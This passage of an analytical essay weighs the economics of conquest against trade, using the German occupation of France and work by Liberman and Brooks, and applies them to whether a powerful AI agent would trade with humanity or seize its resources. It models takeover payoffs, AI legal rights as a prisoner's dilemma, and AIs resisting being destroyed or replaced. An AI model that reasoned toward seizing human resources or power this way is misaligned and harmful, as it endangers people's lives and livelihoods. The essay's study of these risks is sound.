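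The occupation reduced what there was to take. Tax revenue hardly changed in real terms between 1938 and 1943, but it rose from 14 to 25 per cent of official GDP, which implies that GDP fell by 40 per cent or more. The 55.5 per cent of GDP that Germany took in 1943 was therefore only about a third of pre-war output. The actual fall in GDP was probably smaller, because much production had moved to the black market.

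The French case shows that an occupier can extract a great deal from a complex economy for four years, which counts against any claim that specific assets make industrial societies worthless to a conqueror. But none of this evidence shows that Germany gained more by taking than it would have by trading. Occhino and colleagues measured what France paid, not what Germany could have earned from France in peacetime. Liberman deliberately left out the costs of the fighting, and he accepts that conquest typically doesn't pay once those costs and other countries' reactions are included.

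### Why a modern economy may be worth less to a conqueror

In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Brooks questioned part of Liberman's evidence. A population that gives in quickly to an invading army may also give in quickly to an occupier. Countries that were easy to conquer are therefore likely to look profitable, and nobody can observe how much Germany would have extracted from Britain.

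Brooks also disputed Liberman's only case from after 1945. The Soviet Union took a lot from East Germany just after the war, but it later subsidised its Eastern European allies heavily, and a 1988 report put the cost at $17 billion a year. Brooks thought Liberman had not shown that this empire was profitable.

His main argument is that advanced economies have changed since then in ways that lower τ, even if nobody resists. Modern manufacturing depends on workers' training and experience in their own firms, so a conqueror who ships the machines home may get much less use out of them. Production is also spread across borders. A conqueror who might once have captured nearly everything needed to make a car might now get only a gearbox factory. He could sell the gearboxes until the carmaker found a supplier less likely to be bombed or cut off by sanctions.

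Other losses would build up over time. New products need investors willing to risk their money, and an invader can't credibly promise not to confiscate the returns. He also has to watch his new subjects for shirking, which is harder to spot in an engineer than in a labourer, and close supervision tends to discourage innovation.

Brooks doesn't claim that any of these arguments is decisive on its own, or that conquest would yield nothing. He concedes that there are too few modern cases to test the arguments properly. Liberman had already pointed out that technology helps occupiers as well as their subjects, since cameras and databases make surveillance easier.

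Some of these obstacles would matter less to an AI agent than to an army. An agent that could operate the machines would not need their trained workers, and one that did its own research would not need outside investors. An agent that could act in many countries at once might take the whole supply chain along with the gearbox factory. The obstacles would restrain an agent that could seize a single country but still needed foreign parts and local engineers, which is a much weaker agent than the one in Bostrom's argument.

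### Whether cooperation is a convergent goal

If trade is useful for many goals, an argument like Bostrom's should apply to it too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two writers who took this view. Waser (2008) argued that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. Hall (2007) expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically because they would gain from trade and comparative advantage.

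Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an agent can write 100 reports or look after ten patients, while a nurse can write one report or look after one patient. The agent gives up ten reports for each patient it looks after, while the nurse gives up only one. If the agent pays her the equivalent of five reports per patient, both gain.

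This proves that trading is better for the agent than ignoring the nurse, but not that it is better than robbing her. She needs a home, food and land to grow it on. If the land and energy that support her could instead run another copy of the agent, that copy would write 100 reports an hour, while hiring the nurse saves the agent only five.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply similarly. In their model, agents trade only when they gain more by trading than by using force. They think Waser is right if trade is the easiest way for an agent to get resources from people, but they consider this a reasonable assumption only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world without others' cooperation, might gain far more by rearranging the places where people live than by trading.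 They give the example of an agent that fills the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of other living things.

The condition at the start of this section leaves out that possibility, because τV counts only what survives of the old economy. Let B be the value of what the agent could build in its place, minus the cost of building it. Taking then pays if:

τV − c + B > sV

In the earlier example with c = 10, taking pays more than trading when B is larger than 6. Specificity does not reduce B, since the agent wants the land and sunlight rather than the teams and the trust. This is probably the most serious weakness in the case for trade, because it applies even if seizure would destroy every specific asset people have.

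However, strength alone is not enough to make an agent stop trading. A decisive advantage lowers c, but it doesn't by itself preserve a hospital's working relationships. If s were 0.4 and B were zero, trading would still yield 40 and taking 34, even at c = 0. To do better by taking, the agent would have to replace people easily or find a much better use for what they occupy. An agent that strong might well manage both, but these are further assumptions.

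Benson-Tilsen and Soares also model an agent that always finds the best strategy. A real agent would have to guess τ, and it might not know which relationships in an economy mattered until it had broken them. This gives a cautious agent a reason to try trade first, since it can seize an economy after trading with it but can't easily do the reverse. A careless agent might make the mistake of seizing it first, and people would suffer as much as the agent did.

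### Legal rights for AI agents

An agent that can't own anything or enforce a contract has few opportunities to trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law, people and AI systems are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to disempower or destroy the other permanently, although the conflict would badly damage both.

Invented payoffs show how this works. The agent's payoff comes first in each pair:

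| | People leave the agent alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves people alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people keep the peace, the agent gets a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace too. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. People face the same payoffs, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1, although each would get 3 if both kept the peace.

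Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the basic rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which companies already have. These rights would let humans and AI systems make long series of small deals that benefit both. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from such trade to be far larger than the gains from war, and compare this to how economic ties tend to promote peace between countries.

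Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful. Peace is then worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But if either side expects the other to attack, it should still attack, because it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Rights can make peace stable once both sides expect it, but they can't create that expectation on their own. Small deals may help build it, since neither side risks much in any one of them.

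The result also depends on what an attacker can keep. If the agent could seize people's businesses in working order and keep collecting 1.5 of the 2 it earned from trade, a successful attack would be worth 5.5 and peace would no longer be its best choice. Legal rights therefore work best where people's contribution is specific to them and hard to replace, and would offer much less protection to people who contributed only land or metal.

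Ownership can also substitute for conquest. By 1989, a quarter of Canada's 500 largest companies were subsidiaries of American ones, and Brooks thinks this helps explain why the United States has no wish to conquer Canada. An AI agent that could lawfully buy shares in a chip factory would have less reason to seize the factory.

But property rights would also let the agent lawfully accumulate the general resources it would want if the convergence thesis is right. It could spend its earnings on machines that do its partners' work, which would make those partners easier to replace. The proposal makes trade more attractive at first, but it may shorten the time that the agent needs to trade. Whether the proposal is worthwhile depends partly on what people do with the extra years of peace.

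### Seeking power without destroying people

Even an agent that prefers taking to trading might not destroy the people it takes from. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss this possibility in a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI. One critic, Rory Svarc, pointed out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. A country that seeks power may also care a little about people elsewhere, and an AI agent might care a little about people too.

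Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this, but they note that countries keep the peace partly by deterrence, which requires each side to be able to hurt the other. People may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful agent. Deterrence is part of c in the condition, and a large enough gap in power removes it. That leaves only what the agent would lose through the seizure itself, which depends on how specific the assets are.

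A gap of that size is less likely if there are many powerful AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues sketch a simple model of this. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving under a single dominant system. With a large population of systems that bargain instead of fighting, about a tenth of them share human values and secure about a tenth of all resources, so humanity survives with that share. Most people would prefer a guaranteed tenth of all resources to a 10 per cent chance of getting all of them.

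They add several reasons why this could fail. The systems might fight, the hostile ones might be able to kill people easily even if others objected, or the friendly ones might be less capable and so bargain badly. Specificity mainly affects the risk of fighting, because systems that depended on one another's specialised factories would lose more in a fight than systems that each needed only sunlight and metal.

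Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI system's desire for power is more likely to end in catastrophe if people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take what they produce and frustrate their goals. An agent in that position gets almost nothing from peace, so s is close to zero. It would gain by seizing even a badly damaged economy, so specificity would hardly restrain it.

Cappelen and colleagues are less convinced that AI systems competing for resources would keep people alive in poverty. They suggest that an agent with a reason to reduce people to subsistence would have the same reason to let them die. This is persuasive if the agent wants only the food and land that people use. But an agent that needs people's skills, such as engineers' ability to run a factory, has a reason to stop at subsistence.

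Germany left the French economy running because it wanted what the French produced. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments alone required a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for 20 years. An agent that depended on people's specific assets might similarly keep those people at work and take most of what they made.
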